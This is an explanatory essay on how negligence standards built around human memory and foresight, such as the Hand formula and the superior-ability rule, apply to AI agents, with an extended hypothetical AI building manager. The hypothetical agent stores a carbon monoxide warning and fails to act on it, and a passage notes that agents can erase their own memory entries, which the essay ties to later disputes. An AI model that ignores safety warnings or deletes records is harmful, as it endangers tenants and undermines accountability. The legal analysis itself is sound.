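# Legal Standards Built Around Human Memory and Foresight, Applied to AI Agents

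## How the law allows for the limits of human minds

Courts often have to decide whether a driver took enough care, whether a landlord knew about a fault, or whether a buyer should have believed a seller. The tests they use developed over centuries of disputes between people. People forget things, react slowly, foresee few of the consequences of their acts, and cannot check everything they are told. Judges allowed for these limits, sometimes explicitly and sometimes without mentioning them.

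An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools and acting without a person approving each step. It may keep every message it receives, and it may predict some events better than any employee could. Companies now give AI agents work that employees used to do, under law that judges and legislatures made with employees in mind. Some of that law applies to AI agents without trouble and some does not, so each legal test has to be examined separately. The law discussed here is mainly that of the United States and England.

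### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can write a law as a rule or as a standard. A rule attaches a fixed result to a fact that anyone can check. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) uses the speed limit as an example. If the limit is 65 miles an hour, a driver going 66 has broken the law, and nothing else about the journey matters. A standard states a principle and leaves a judge or jury to apply it to the facts afterwards. A law telling drivers to go "no faster than is reasonable" would be a standard, and a court applying it would have to consider the weather, the traffic and the road conditions.

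*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while courts decide what a standard requires afterward. Rules therefore tend to cost more to write, and standards cost more to use, both for the person deciding what to do and for the court that later judges it.

In practice, the line between rules and standards is blurred. Korobkin imagines a standard requiring landlords to provide "habitable" flats. If a court decides that a flat without heating fails the standard, and later courts follow that decision for every unheated flat, the standard now contains a rule about heating. Courts must still judge problems such as insects and leaking roofs case by case. The central test of accident law, what a reasonable person would have done, is close to a pure standard because it includes no fact that automatically makes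 conduct careless or careful.

The openness of legal standards is the main reason to think existing law can handle AI agents. Korobkin points out that standards age better than rules when technology changes. A rule that excuses manufacturers from installing an expensive safety device goes out of date once the device becomes cheap, while a standard requiring every precaution worth its cost needs no amendment. Similarly, a court could already apply "reasonable care" to an agent's work without a new statute. But a company setting up an agent has to decide in advance how much the agent will store, forecast and check, and under a standard the company learns only afterwards whether it chose correctly.

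### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The person suing has to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the defendant owed this person a duty to take care.
- **Breach:** the defendant took less care than the standard of care, meaning the level of care against which a court judges conduct.
- **Causation:** the breach led to the harm.
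- **Harm:** the person suffered an injury or loss for which the law gives compensation.

The duty can be owed to strangers. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the judges held that a producer could owe a duty to a drinker it had never dealt with. *AI and the Law* (2025), by the Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, sets out two requirements for causation in English law. The harm must be one that would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and harm of that kind must have been reasonably foreseeable.

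The Commission's example shows how a claim can satisfy the foreseeability requirement and still fail because there was no breach. A household robot that has passed an enormous number of tests without hurting anyone injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why. The makers would have a weak argument that no one could have foreseen the accident, because even a very small risk can count as foreseeable, and the claimant does not have to show that anyone could have predicted the exact mechanism. A machine that moves around the same rooms as a baby might hurt the baby. But if the makers took every reasonable precaution, they committed no breach and owe nothing, so the family bears the loss.

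Much therefore depends on breach, and on how much care is reasonable. Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* opens with the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential American summary of the law, which lists three primary factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, the foreseeable severity of the harm, and the burden of precautions to remove or reduce the risk. Judge Learned Hand had expressed the same factors algebraically in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947).

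The case concerned a barge, the *Anna C*, moored in New York Harbor in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines, and the barge broke loose with five others and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat. But the bargee, the man in charge of the barge, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier, so nobody was on board to notice the leak, and she sank. The court had to decide whether his absence was a lack of care on the part of the barge's owner. Hand wrote that the answer depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent when

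B < P × L

Suppose a storm is approaching a crowded harbor, the chance of a barge breaking away is 1 in 100 a day, the damage would be $50,000, and a watchman who could prevent it costs $100 a day. P × L is $500, which is more than $100, so the owner should pay for the watchman. In calm weather, if the chance is 1 in 10,000, P × L is only $5 and the owner may leave the barge empty. In the actual case, barges were constantly moving in wartime traffic, and Hand thought it fair to require someone on board during daylight working hours. The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss from the sinking.

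Trials seldom work this way. In *McCarty v. Pheasant Run* (1987), a hotel guest sued after an intruder forced open the sliding glass door of her room. She lost before the jury and on appeal. Judge Richard Posner, a leading advocate of economic reasoning in law, observed that no one had told the jury what new locks for every room would cost or whether they would have kept the intruder out. He thought the formula was more useful for analysis than for running a trial, since the parties rarely supply the numbers and juries have to judge the factors intuitively. If an AI agent recorded a probability of harm before the accident, the jury would have at least one of the three numbers, and it would come from the defendant's own system.

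### Where human limits come in

Human limits shape the level of care that courts demand. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, gave the classic account in *The Common Law* (1881), which Open Casebook reprints in part. He wrote that courts ask what would be blameworthy in a person of ordinary intelligence and forethought, even if the defendant did his best. English judges had already rejected the plea of having done one's best in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Holmes reasoned that a man born hasty and awkward must still meet the common standard because his accidents hurt his neighbors as much as anyone else's. He also gave the practical reason that no court can measure a person's powers precisely. That second reason is weaker for software, which its makers can test thousands of times under controlled conditions.

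The ordinary level is a human level, though, as *Carroll Towing* shows. After setting out his formula, Hand added that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Even a man who lives on his barge has to go ashore at times, and his need for rest and company is part of B, the burden of the precaution. A sensor in the hull has no such need, so B falls to the price of the device, and an absence that was reasonable for a man becomes hard to defend for a machine. Limits on foresight affect P, because the Restatement refers to *foreseeable* likelihood, meaning the chance of harm as someone in the actor's place could have judged it beforehand.

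A person's limits can also excuse a failure outright. Holmes's example is a blind man, whom the law does not require "to see at his peril". He must consider his blindness when deciding what to do and where to go, but if he is properly in a place, he is not to blame for missing a danger he could have detected only by sight. The law treats very young children similarly. Holmes confined the excuse to a distinct defect that everyone can recognize and that makes the precaution impossible. Ordinary forgetfulness does not qualify, and courts allow for it, if at all, when they set the general level of care.

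The human limits that are hardest to spot are the ones no legal text mentions. Police officers cannot watch every road, so they catch only some of the drivers who exceed the 65 mph limit. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) argues more generally that enforcement depends on the attention and staffing of human organizations, so officials detect only part of the lawbreaking. If the fine is $200 and officers catch one speeder in fifty, speeding costs an average of $4 a trip. If an AI agent read every roadside camera and caught every speeder, the cost would rise to $200 without any change to the statute. Kolt expects that such "perfect enforcement" would change people's relationship with the law, and probably not for the better.

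Unspoken assumptions of this sort may be common. Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, count the rules on authority, negligence, consent and record-keeping among those that assume human conduct (*Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*). A new kind of actor could do the most damage unnoticed where such assumptions are unspoken. If a judge openly allows for a human weakness, a later judge can ask whether an AI agent shares it, but nothing in a rule's wording prompts that question when the rule works only because people are forgetful or busy.

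### Who pays when an agent causes harm

An AI agent cannot be a defendant, because it lacks legal personality, the status that allows a human being or a company to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The Law Commission says this is the position in England. So does the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group whose statements of the law do not bind the courts, in a Legal Statement of July 2026 by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. In the United States, Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count at least four states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills on AI consciousness or personhood since 2022. But Hoel and Aguirre also report that Delaware is exploring a form of company run entirely by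 an AI agent, and some scholars propose giving agents legal duties of their own. For now, if anyone pays, it is the developer, the company that builds the AI system, or the deployer, the person or company that puts it to work.

In England, someone harmed by an AI system must usually show that a person or company was careless. An employer is normally liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer did nothing wrong, which lawyers call vicarious liability. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's conclusion that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system's actions as such. Strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness, generally covers AI only inside a tangible product, and most standalone software falls outside it. In the Taskforce's view, careless users of AI are likely to be liable for foreseeable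 harm, and developers of narrow, task-specific applications may often owe a duty of care. The companies behind general-purpose models are less likely to be liable when the harm comes from a use they could not foresee.

This makes the agent's own performance relevant only indirectly, but a court can hardly decide whether a landlord was careless in leaving its boilers to an agent without some idea of how well the agent should have looked after them.

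### The building manager

Suppose an AI agent manages 400 rented flats for a property company. It reads tenants' messages, books repairs and files safety documents. Fourteen months ago, a tenant wrote that the boiler flame was yellow. A yellow flame can mean that a boiler is giving off carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that people cannot see or smell. The agent stored the message and now estimates a 1 in 500 chance that the boiler will leak this year. It also accepts a contractor's certificate that the boiler is safe, although a public register contradicts it. The boiler leaks and poisons a tenant.

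The parties are unlikely to argue much about duty or harm, or about causation if an inspection would have found the fault. Their dispute is over breach. Suppose a court would value the injury at £1 million and an engineer's visit costs £100. On the agent's estimate, P × L is £2,000, twenty times the cost of the visit. Even if that estimate was ten times too high, the correct figure is £200, which is still twice the cost of the visit, so the company should have sent the engineer.

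If any competent manager would have sent an engineer on the day the message arrived, then a human manager in the same office and the agent would both have failed on that day, and the agent's better memory would make no difference to the case. Their positions differ later, because after fourteen months and thousands of other messages the human may well have forgotten the yellow flame. Asked about that boiler, the manager would think of it as one of 400 and put the risk at, say, 1 in 100,000 a year. P × L is then £10, which is too low to justify the cost of a special visit. Few busy managers would look up a public register when they had a certificate in front of them.

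If the agent is judged as that human manager would be, the company may owe nothing, even though its own system had stored the warning and estimated the risk numerically. If not, the court needs another standard. Choosing one is difficult because an AI system may be more skilled than a human in some respects and less skilled in others, as the Law Commission recognized when it asked how to assess such a system's care. Kolt notes that companies and governments have had more than human powers for centuries, so courts have faced a version of this problem before. He calls the courts' record "mixed".

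## What AI agents remember and foresee in practice

The case against the property company holds only if its agent could find the tenant's message after fourteen months and the agent's estimate of 1 in 500 was at least somewhat reliable. Neither is a safe assumption about AI agents in December 2026. They can store far more than a person can remember, but they may fail to use what they have stored. AI forecasts beat the best human ones in at least one domain and roughly match them in others, but there is little evidence about how accurate they are for many of the risks that end up in court.

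### Four kinds of memory

"Memory" can mean four different parts of an AI agent, and each loses information in its own way.

The model's weights are the billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. They hold general knowledge, such as the link between a yellow flame and carbon monoxide. Nobody can look up that knowledge as an entry in a list, and where it is missing or wrong, the model may give a plausible false answer with no sign that it is wrong. Everyday use does not normally change the weights, so they keep no record of a tenant's message. Further training does change them and can damage knowledge they already held. *ForgetBench* (2026), a test of this kind of forgetting, attributes it to interference among the weights.

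The context window is the text a model can take in at one time, including its instructions, the current conversation and any documents it has opened. When a long task fills the window, the software around the model has to drop or condense older material. A new session usually starts with an empty window. The model can also miss text that is still in the window.

An external memory store is a database that the agent writes to and searches. According to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), early systems of this kind preserved facts about users, their preferences and their history, so that an assistant did not have to start over each time. The agent can use information from the store only if it saved that information and a later search finds it.

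Activity logs record the messages an agent received, the tools it used and the results it got. Deployers keep them for engineers, auditors and sometimes courts. A log omits whatever the deployer chose not to record, and the deployer may delete old entries on a schedule. The agent may have no access to the log. If the yellow-flame message survived only in a log the agent couldn't read, the company still had the message, but the agent was working as though it had never arrived. Whether the law would treat the company as knowing what the message said is a separate question.

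### From storing a warning to acting on it

A stored message prevents a leak only if the agent retrieves it at the right moment and recognizes that it matters. Perfect recall therefore has to mean both keeping every item and being able to retrieve it when it matters.

Researchers have mostly tested retrieval. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) describes a common test, LongMemEval, which has 500 questions, each with a history of several conversations that contains the answer. Some questions ask for a fact the user stated once, and others for something the assistant recommended or a preference the user only implied. Others require the system to combine facts from two or more conversations. The building agent would have to do this if a tenant mentioned a yellow flame in March and headaches, a symptom of carbon monoxide poisoning, in May. A second test, MemoryAgentBench, includes questions that isolate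 retrieval. *CMI-Mem* (2026) explains that to answer correctly, the system must have kept the fact when it wrote to memory and must still be able to find it when asked.

Both tests give the system a question, though, which is a strong hint that there is something to find. Nobody asks a building agent what color the flame was in a particular flat, so it has to think to check and then recognize why the answer matters.

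*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) comes closer to that situation, because it tests agents that use tools to carry out tasks. Its pilot covered 9,940 scored episodes and included three common ways of building a memory:

- Embedding retrieval turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers, and then fetches the passages closest to the current task. A search about gas safety might miss a message that mentions only a funny-looking flame.
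- Summarization has a language model condense past sessions. A summary might reduce the yellow flame to "minor boiler query".
- Extraction has a language model pick out individual facts to keep. It works only if the model sees, on the day, that a fact will be worth having.

Across the implementations, agents that demonstrably had the correct fact in their context did not act on it about half the time (an "ignore rate" of 0.45 to 0.53). The pilot used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and current models may do much better. The pilot is therefore good evidence that this kind of failure exists but weak evidence of how common it is today.

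The success rates for storing, finding and acting on warnings multiply. Suppose an agent stores 99% of safety warnings, its later searches find 90% of those, and it acts on half of the warnings it finds. It then acts on 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.50, or about 45%, of all warnings. Storing the last 1% would barely change that figure. Although the agent acts on fewer than half of the warnings, a lawyer who later searched the company's archive would find nearly all of them there.

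Some forgetting is deliberate. MemoryAgentBench also checks whether a system overwrites or suppresses information that the user has withdrawn. An agent should, for example, stop treating a boiler as faulty after it has been repaired. *Selective Forgetting* tests a module meant to shrink the memory store without making retrieval worse. A deployer that turns on such a feature decides what kinds of things its agent will forget, which no employer can do with an employee.

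### What a probability is worth

The first thing to check about an agent's foresight is its calibration. An agent is well calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Nobody can check this from a single case. If the agent gives a boiler a 1 in 500 chance of leaking and the boiler leaks, the estimate may still have been right.

Even 400 boilers are too few to show whether the estimated risk is right. If each has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking in a year, the company should expect 0.8 leaks and has a 45% chance of seeing none. If the true risk is ten times lower, the chance of seeing none is 92%. Since a year without leaks is plausible either way, it does little to show which risk is right. A developer that pooled a year's records from 100,000 boilers could tell easily, because it would expect 200 leaks in one case and 20 in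 the other.

Calibration alone is also not enough to make forecasts useful. An agent that gave every boiler the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide which one to inspect. Forecasting contests therefore use scores that reward both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

### People against AI forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a regular contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. For a question whose answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

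100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the bots had given the event 50% and the professionals 60%, the bots would score about −18. Zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average for each season:

| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
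|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots' score for the second quarter of 2025 is what they would get if they gave every event that happened 49% and the professionals gave it 60%. In summer 2026, the equivalent figures were 59.8% for the bots and 60% for the professionals. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time by chance.

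Other contests point to rough parity. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In the previous season's Cup, people took the top two places and an AI came third. But *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that each Cup has only about fifty questions and involves a lot of luck, so one win is modest evidence. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces an interim table from August 20 with bots in first, fourth and fifth place. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people.

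The Forecasting Research Institute uses its benchmark, ForecastBench, to compare AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Its report, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, acknowledges that the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes the finding of parity in *Not So Fast*. It says language models have not equaled its superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also cites the "large margin" by which professionals had beaten bots on Metaculus, but the two 2026 seasons have made that argument out of date.

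These results describe the best AI forecasters, which a deployer may not have. Wilson's combined team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and people still took the top four individual places. The leading systems are usually specialized forecasters. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. A building agent that runs on a cheap general model could forecast much worse than either.

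### Hurricanes and company earnings

Superhuman foresight means predicting outcomes in some domain more accurately than the best people do. The clearest example is forecasting a hurricane's path. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared Google DeepMind's model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center, using data up to September 6, 2026. The model's track errors were as much as 30% smaller at five days, which would reduce a 200-nautical-mile miss to 140. The model beat the official track forecasts at most lead times for the second year running. It can give an extra day of warning, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026).

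*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore in early October.

The advantage is narrow even within hurricane forecasting. Lowry found that DeepMind's model predicted storm strength only as well as the official forecast, and that an aid that blends several models and corrects their biases did better than both. A European AI model that had tracked storms well the season before was so bad at predicting their strength that historical averages would have been more accurate. Its developers introduced a correction in August. DeepMind's forecasts can also change sharply from one run to the next. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, the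 model had the smallest track errors of any forecast, but at first its predictions shifted far more between runs than the official ones. Human forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, because officials cannot order and cancel evacuations every six hours.

The evidence from business is less certain. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that a system from the startup Samaya beat analysts' estimates of company earnings 40 times out of 50. Most large American companies report earnings above analysts' estimates in a typical quarter, so a forecaster that simply guessed a little higher than the analysts would also beat them often. The odds of doing this well by coin toss, about one in 84,000, therefore overstate how hard the result was to achieve.

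### Predicting what a precaution would do

Forecasting contests mostly use questions about what will happen. A company deciding whether to take a precaution needs to know what would happen with it and without it, and AI forecasters have a weaker record on such conditional questions (if X happens, how likely is Y?). Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

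Causal questions are harder still. If managers send engineers to the boilers that look worst, recently visited boilers may leak more often than the rest, and an agent that reasoned only from that pattern would conclude that visits do no good. Forecasters can reduce this problem by accounting for more variables, such as a boiler's age and past faults. At least one company attempts something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The Hand formula relies on causal forecasts, because whether a £100 visit is worth paying for depends on how much it lowers the chance of a leak.

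Forecasters can also be wrong about a whole subject. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did. One such miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence, and Alexander describes underestimates of AI progress every year.

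### Abilities that no person has

AI systems may remember and foresee more than people can, and they may also have abilities with no close human equivalent. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) listed ten such abilities that AI agents "might soon" have, arguing that courts would struggle to ask how the law would treat a person who did the same things. As of December 2026, some of the ten are much further along than others.

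| Ability on O'Keefe's list | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reading dozens of books a day with perfect recall | Uneven: the reading is possible, the perfect recall is not |
| Memories that do not decay | Uneven: stored text stays the same, but agents can fail to find or use it |
| Copying itself and delegating tasks to the copies | Exists |
| Reasoning almost perfectly about what its copies are thinking | Projected |
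| Dealing with hundreds of people at once | Exists |
| Erasing its own memory | Exists where the deployer lets the agent edit its memory store |
| Letting other models see its internal workings | Exists in research, where developers control the access |
| Using tools made only for AI agents | Exists |
| Communicating in artificial languages | Mostly projected |
| Reasoning in internal numbers instead of words | Mostly projected, beyond experiments |

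The list leaves out foresight, which varies too much by task for one label. AI is superhuman at predicting hurricane tracks, about as good as the best people at forecasting general news questions, and unproven at predicting the effects of a precaution.

An agent's power to erase its memory may cause the most trouble in a dispute. Unlike a manager, who cannot choose to forget the yellow-flame message, an agent with permission to edit its memory store can delete the entry. The only remaining copy may then be in the activity log, if the deployer kept one.

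## The reasonable person and actors with above-average abilities

An AI agent may store far more information than a person can and still miss what matters in it. To decide how much care to expect from such an actor, a court must first know whether unusually high or low ability changes the standard of care. English judges answered part of that question in 1837, when a lawyer pleaded his client's limited intelligence.

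### A haystack in Shropshire

Menlove built a hayrick, a large stack of hay, near the boundary of his land in Shropshire, close to two cottages his neighbor Vaughan owned. Carelessly stacked hay can ferment and catch fire on its own, and over five weeks people repeatedly warned Menlove about his rick. According to the report of *Vaughan v. Menlove* in Open Casebook's *Negligence*, when someone advised him to take it down, he said "he would chance it". He made a chimney through the hay instead. The rick still caught fire, perhaps because of the chimney, and the flames spread through his barn and stables to the cottages and destroyed them.

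The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to act with the caution of a prudent man, and the jury found against him. His lawyer asked for a new trial, arguing that the proper test was whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, the lawyer said, Menlove should not have to pay for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence".

Chief Justice Tindal refused to make liability depend on each person's own judgment. Judgment varies endlessly, he said, so such a standard would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual" and would give juries no rule at all. Juries had long been able to apply the prudent-man standard in other disputes. For example, a person who borrowed a horse had to pay for it if he left the stable door open and thieves took the horse.

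The facts did not help Menlove's plea. He had weeks of warnings and had insured his stock. One of the other judges thought he had his insurance in mind when he said he would chance it. This suggests that he understood the risk and let his neighbor share it. The building agent is in a similar position, since it also had a warning and left things as they were.

### Who gets an allowance

The law does adjust the standard for some people. Under the Restatement (Third), sections of which appear in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*, a court compares a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. A child under five cannot be negligent. This allowance does not apply when a child does something dangerous that adults normally do. In *Dellwo v. Pearson* (1961), a twelve-year-old drove a motorboat across a woman's fishing line on a Minnesota lake.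 Her reel broke, and a piece of it injured her eye. The court held him to the adult standard of care because people who see a boat, car or plane coming cannot tell whether a child is operating it. Similarly, a tenant who reports a fault by message may not know whether a person or an AI agent is reading it.

The Restatement also holds a physically disabled person to the care that a reasonably careful person with the same disability would take, which can include extra precautions. In *Smith v. Sneller* (1942), a nearly blind salesman who carried no cane fell into a trench in a Philadelphia sidewalk and lost his case. In *Davis v. Feinstein* (1952), a blind man who was tapping the ground with a cane fell into an open cellarway and won. Adults with a mental disability get no such allowance, although some courts excuse a sudden breakdown the person had no reason to expect. Beginners get no allowance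 either, and a Michigan court held a learner in a driving course to the standard of licensed drivers.

The standard is higher for professionals. Someone who practices a profession or trade must normally show the skill and knowledge of its members in good standing. The Restatement (Second) applies this rule to surgeons and lawyers as well as carpenters, blacksmiths and plumbers.

A deployer would struggle to claim any of the allowances. An agent that reads about a yellow flame and does not see why it matters has a shortcoming closer to a mental one than a physical one. William Prosser, a leading American scholar of accident law, explained the rule for physical disability by saying that a blind or lame man "is entitled to live in the world". Software has no such entitlement, and the deployer chose to use it. Even if a court compared the agent's blind spot to blindness, the deployer would still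 need the equivalent of a cane, such as a second check for messages about gas.

### The superior-ability rule

American law's superior-ability rule requires an actor with more skill, knowledge or memory than most people to use that ability. The Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted the two main versions of the rule in *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015).

Section 289 of the Restatement (Second), from 1965, requires an actor to recognize a risk if a reasonable man would do so while exercising such "superior attention, perception, memory, knowledge, intelligence, and judgment as the actor himself has". An official comment explains that everyone must exercise at least a minimum of these qualities, and that a person who has more must use the extra "in a manner reasonable under the circumstances".

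Under section 12 of the Restatement (Third), from 2010, an actor's "skills or knowledge that exceed those possessed by most others" are "circumstances to be taken into account" in deciding whether the actor behaved as a reasonably careful person. The section omits the earlier list of faculties, which included memory. The drafters' notes trace section 12 partly to the comment on section 289, so they may not have meant to drop anything. Still, a good memory is not obviously a skill. A lawyer relying on section 12 would do better to argue that the tenant's message was knowledge the building agent had, but would then have to deal with the possibility that the agent could not find it.

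In *Dakter*, a driver with 31 years' experience was driving a 65-foot truck when he collided with a car turning left at a wet junction. An expert witness testified that truck drivers should cut their speed by a third on wet pavement and that an empty trailer takes longer to stop. Many ordinary motorists would know neither fact. The trial judge told the jury to measure the driver against a reasonable truck driver, and the jury put 65% of the blame on him.

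He appealed, arguing that the judge had held him to a higher standard than other motorists. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. In its view, the standard was ordinary care for everyone, and the driver's training was one of the circumstances. The jury therefore had to decide what a careful person would do if they knew how an empty truck behaves on a wet road. The court had already adopted the superior-ability rule in *Osborne v. Montgomery* (1931).

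The jurors in *Dakter* also heard a standard instruction that nobody has to "remember the existence of every condition of which a person has had knowledge". Ordinary care thus allows for some forgetting. Under section 289, it should allow less for a person with a superior memory.

The rule's scope is disputed. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result in *Dakter* but thought the instruction was wrong, because professional and amateur drivers share the same roads and owe each other the same care. She would have kept the rule for settings such as medicine, where everyone needs the special skill. The official comment on section 12 also limits the rule. If two skiers collide and one turns out to be an instructor, the comment treats the instructor's expertise as a matter of luck for the other skier. As Open Casebook explains, the comment favors counting expertise where the activity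 carries "distinctive and significant dangers", or where the injured person already had a relationship with the expert and reasonably relied on the expertise. A Louisiana court used the first ground against a power company with high-voltage lines. A Massachusetts court considered a hockey coach's experience after a helmet he had supplied failed to protect a player.

The building case could fit both. Gas boilers can kill, and the tenant already had a relationship with the company, though she would have to show that she relied on its system. The case of an AI-driven car that hits a stranger is more like the ski instructor's, so a court that followed the comment might ignore the car's faster reactions.

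### Why the rule works in only one direction

For mental abilities, the law comes close to a simple formula:

required level = the higher of the ordinary level and the actor's own level

Suppose an ordinary manager would remember a safety warning for six months. A manager who forgets it after two months must still meet the ordinary manager's standard, while one who remembers it for two years must make reasonable use of it for that whole time.

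There are reasons for this, though it looks unfair to both of them. Holmes's point about the hasty and awkward man's neighbors justifies the common minimum. His argument about able people was based on blame. He wrote that an intelligent and prudent man is answerable when "he fails to exercise the foresight of which he is capable". Someone who remembers the yellow flame and does nothing has less excuse than someone who forgot it.

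If expertise brings more liability, people have less reason to acquire it, and the comment on section 12 gives this as a reason for ignoring expertise in collisions between strangers. The worry may be greater with AI agents. A person takes years to become an expert, while a company can change how much its agent stores by altering a setting, and it might choose less storage to reduce its liability. The ordinary minimum limits what the company could gain, because it would still have to pay for any leak that a careful human manager would have prevented.

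### Does the rule already cover AI agents?

One could argue that the superior-ability rule settles the building case without any new law:

1. The standard of care applies to what the agent does.
2. The agent has a better memory, or better foresight, than most people.
3. An actor with superior abilities must use them.
4. The agent did not use them, so there was negligence and the company should pay.

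The first premise is false as it stands because an AI agent is not a legal person, and Section 3 of the Restatement (Third), as Open Casebook reprints it, begins "A person acts negligently if the person does not exercise reasonable care". Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that accident law is designed for either a tool that somebody controls or a person who can be responsible, and that modern AI is neither. They propose using an AI's observable features as evidence about the people behind it, without making the AI a legal person. Its predictions would stand in for foresight, and its safety design for a standard of care.

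The premise can be repaired along those lines. The property company is a legal person, and the equipment it owns is one of its circumstances. A company with a working gas detector in its factory could hardly defend itself by arguing that a person would not have smelled the leak. But under the repaired premise, the tenant must instead prove that the company was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent. A company that did all this well might owe her nothing, even though the agent ignored her message.

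The second premise treats ability as a single trait. This is usually accurate enough for people, because a manager with a remarkable memory will also understand why a yellow flame matters. But an agent that can find most warnings may act on only 45% of them, as in the earlier example. If a careful human manager acts on 70%, the agent may do worse despite having the better memory. Mukherjee and Chang describe a real accident with the same pattern. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise detected and tracked a pedestrian after a collision but did not recognize that she was trapped underneath. It then pulled over, as it routinely did after a collision, and dragged her along the road.

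Section 289 suggests that a court would imagine a sensible manager who has the agent's storage, because its test is what a reasonable man would have recognized if he had the actor's superior faculties. That manager would have seen the danger. This standard combines human judgment with the agent's storage, and perhaps no person or agent can meet it today. *Vaughan* suggests that this is no defense, since the minimum standard applied to Menlove did not depend on whether he could meet it. Unlike Menlove, a deployer can also supply the missing judgment by having a person read every message about gas.

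The third premise is right but weaker than it looks. Under section 12, superior ability is one circumstance among several, and the official comment calls it a "mere circumstance". It should count for a lot in the building case, because a search costs almost nothing and carbon monoxide can kill. It should count for less if the agent would need an expensive search through millions of messages to answer a question about a dripping tap. Nobody can tell a deployer in advance how much weight a jury will give it, and jurors may give it too much. The section's drafters acknowledged that it is hard to explain to a jury the difference between extra ability and a higher standard. It will be harder still if a witness has said that the system never forgets.

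So the rule probably applies to the building case, but only through the company's own conduct, and its weight is uncertain. Some scholars would prefer a separate standard for machines, often called the "reasonable computer".

### What is common and what is right

All these rules depend on the word "reasonable", which could mean what people usually do or what they ought to do. The choice between these meanings matters more with AI agents. If few managers check certificates against the public register, the company did nothing wrong by the usual standard when it accepted one without checking. But if "reasonable" means what people ought to do, it is easy to justify requiring the check, because an agent can do it in a second.

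Legal writers usually deny that the reasonable person is the average person, who may sometimes text while driving. To test what the public thinks, Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, surveyed more than 200 people about thirteen quantities with some legal relevance, such as the number of weeks by which a building project overruns. As he expected, the amount people considered reasonable fell between the amounts they thought average and ideal. For example, people who thought the average overrun was six weeks and the ideal was zero might call three weeks reasonable.

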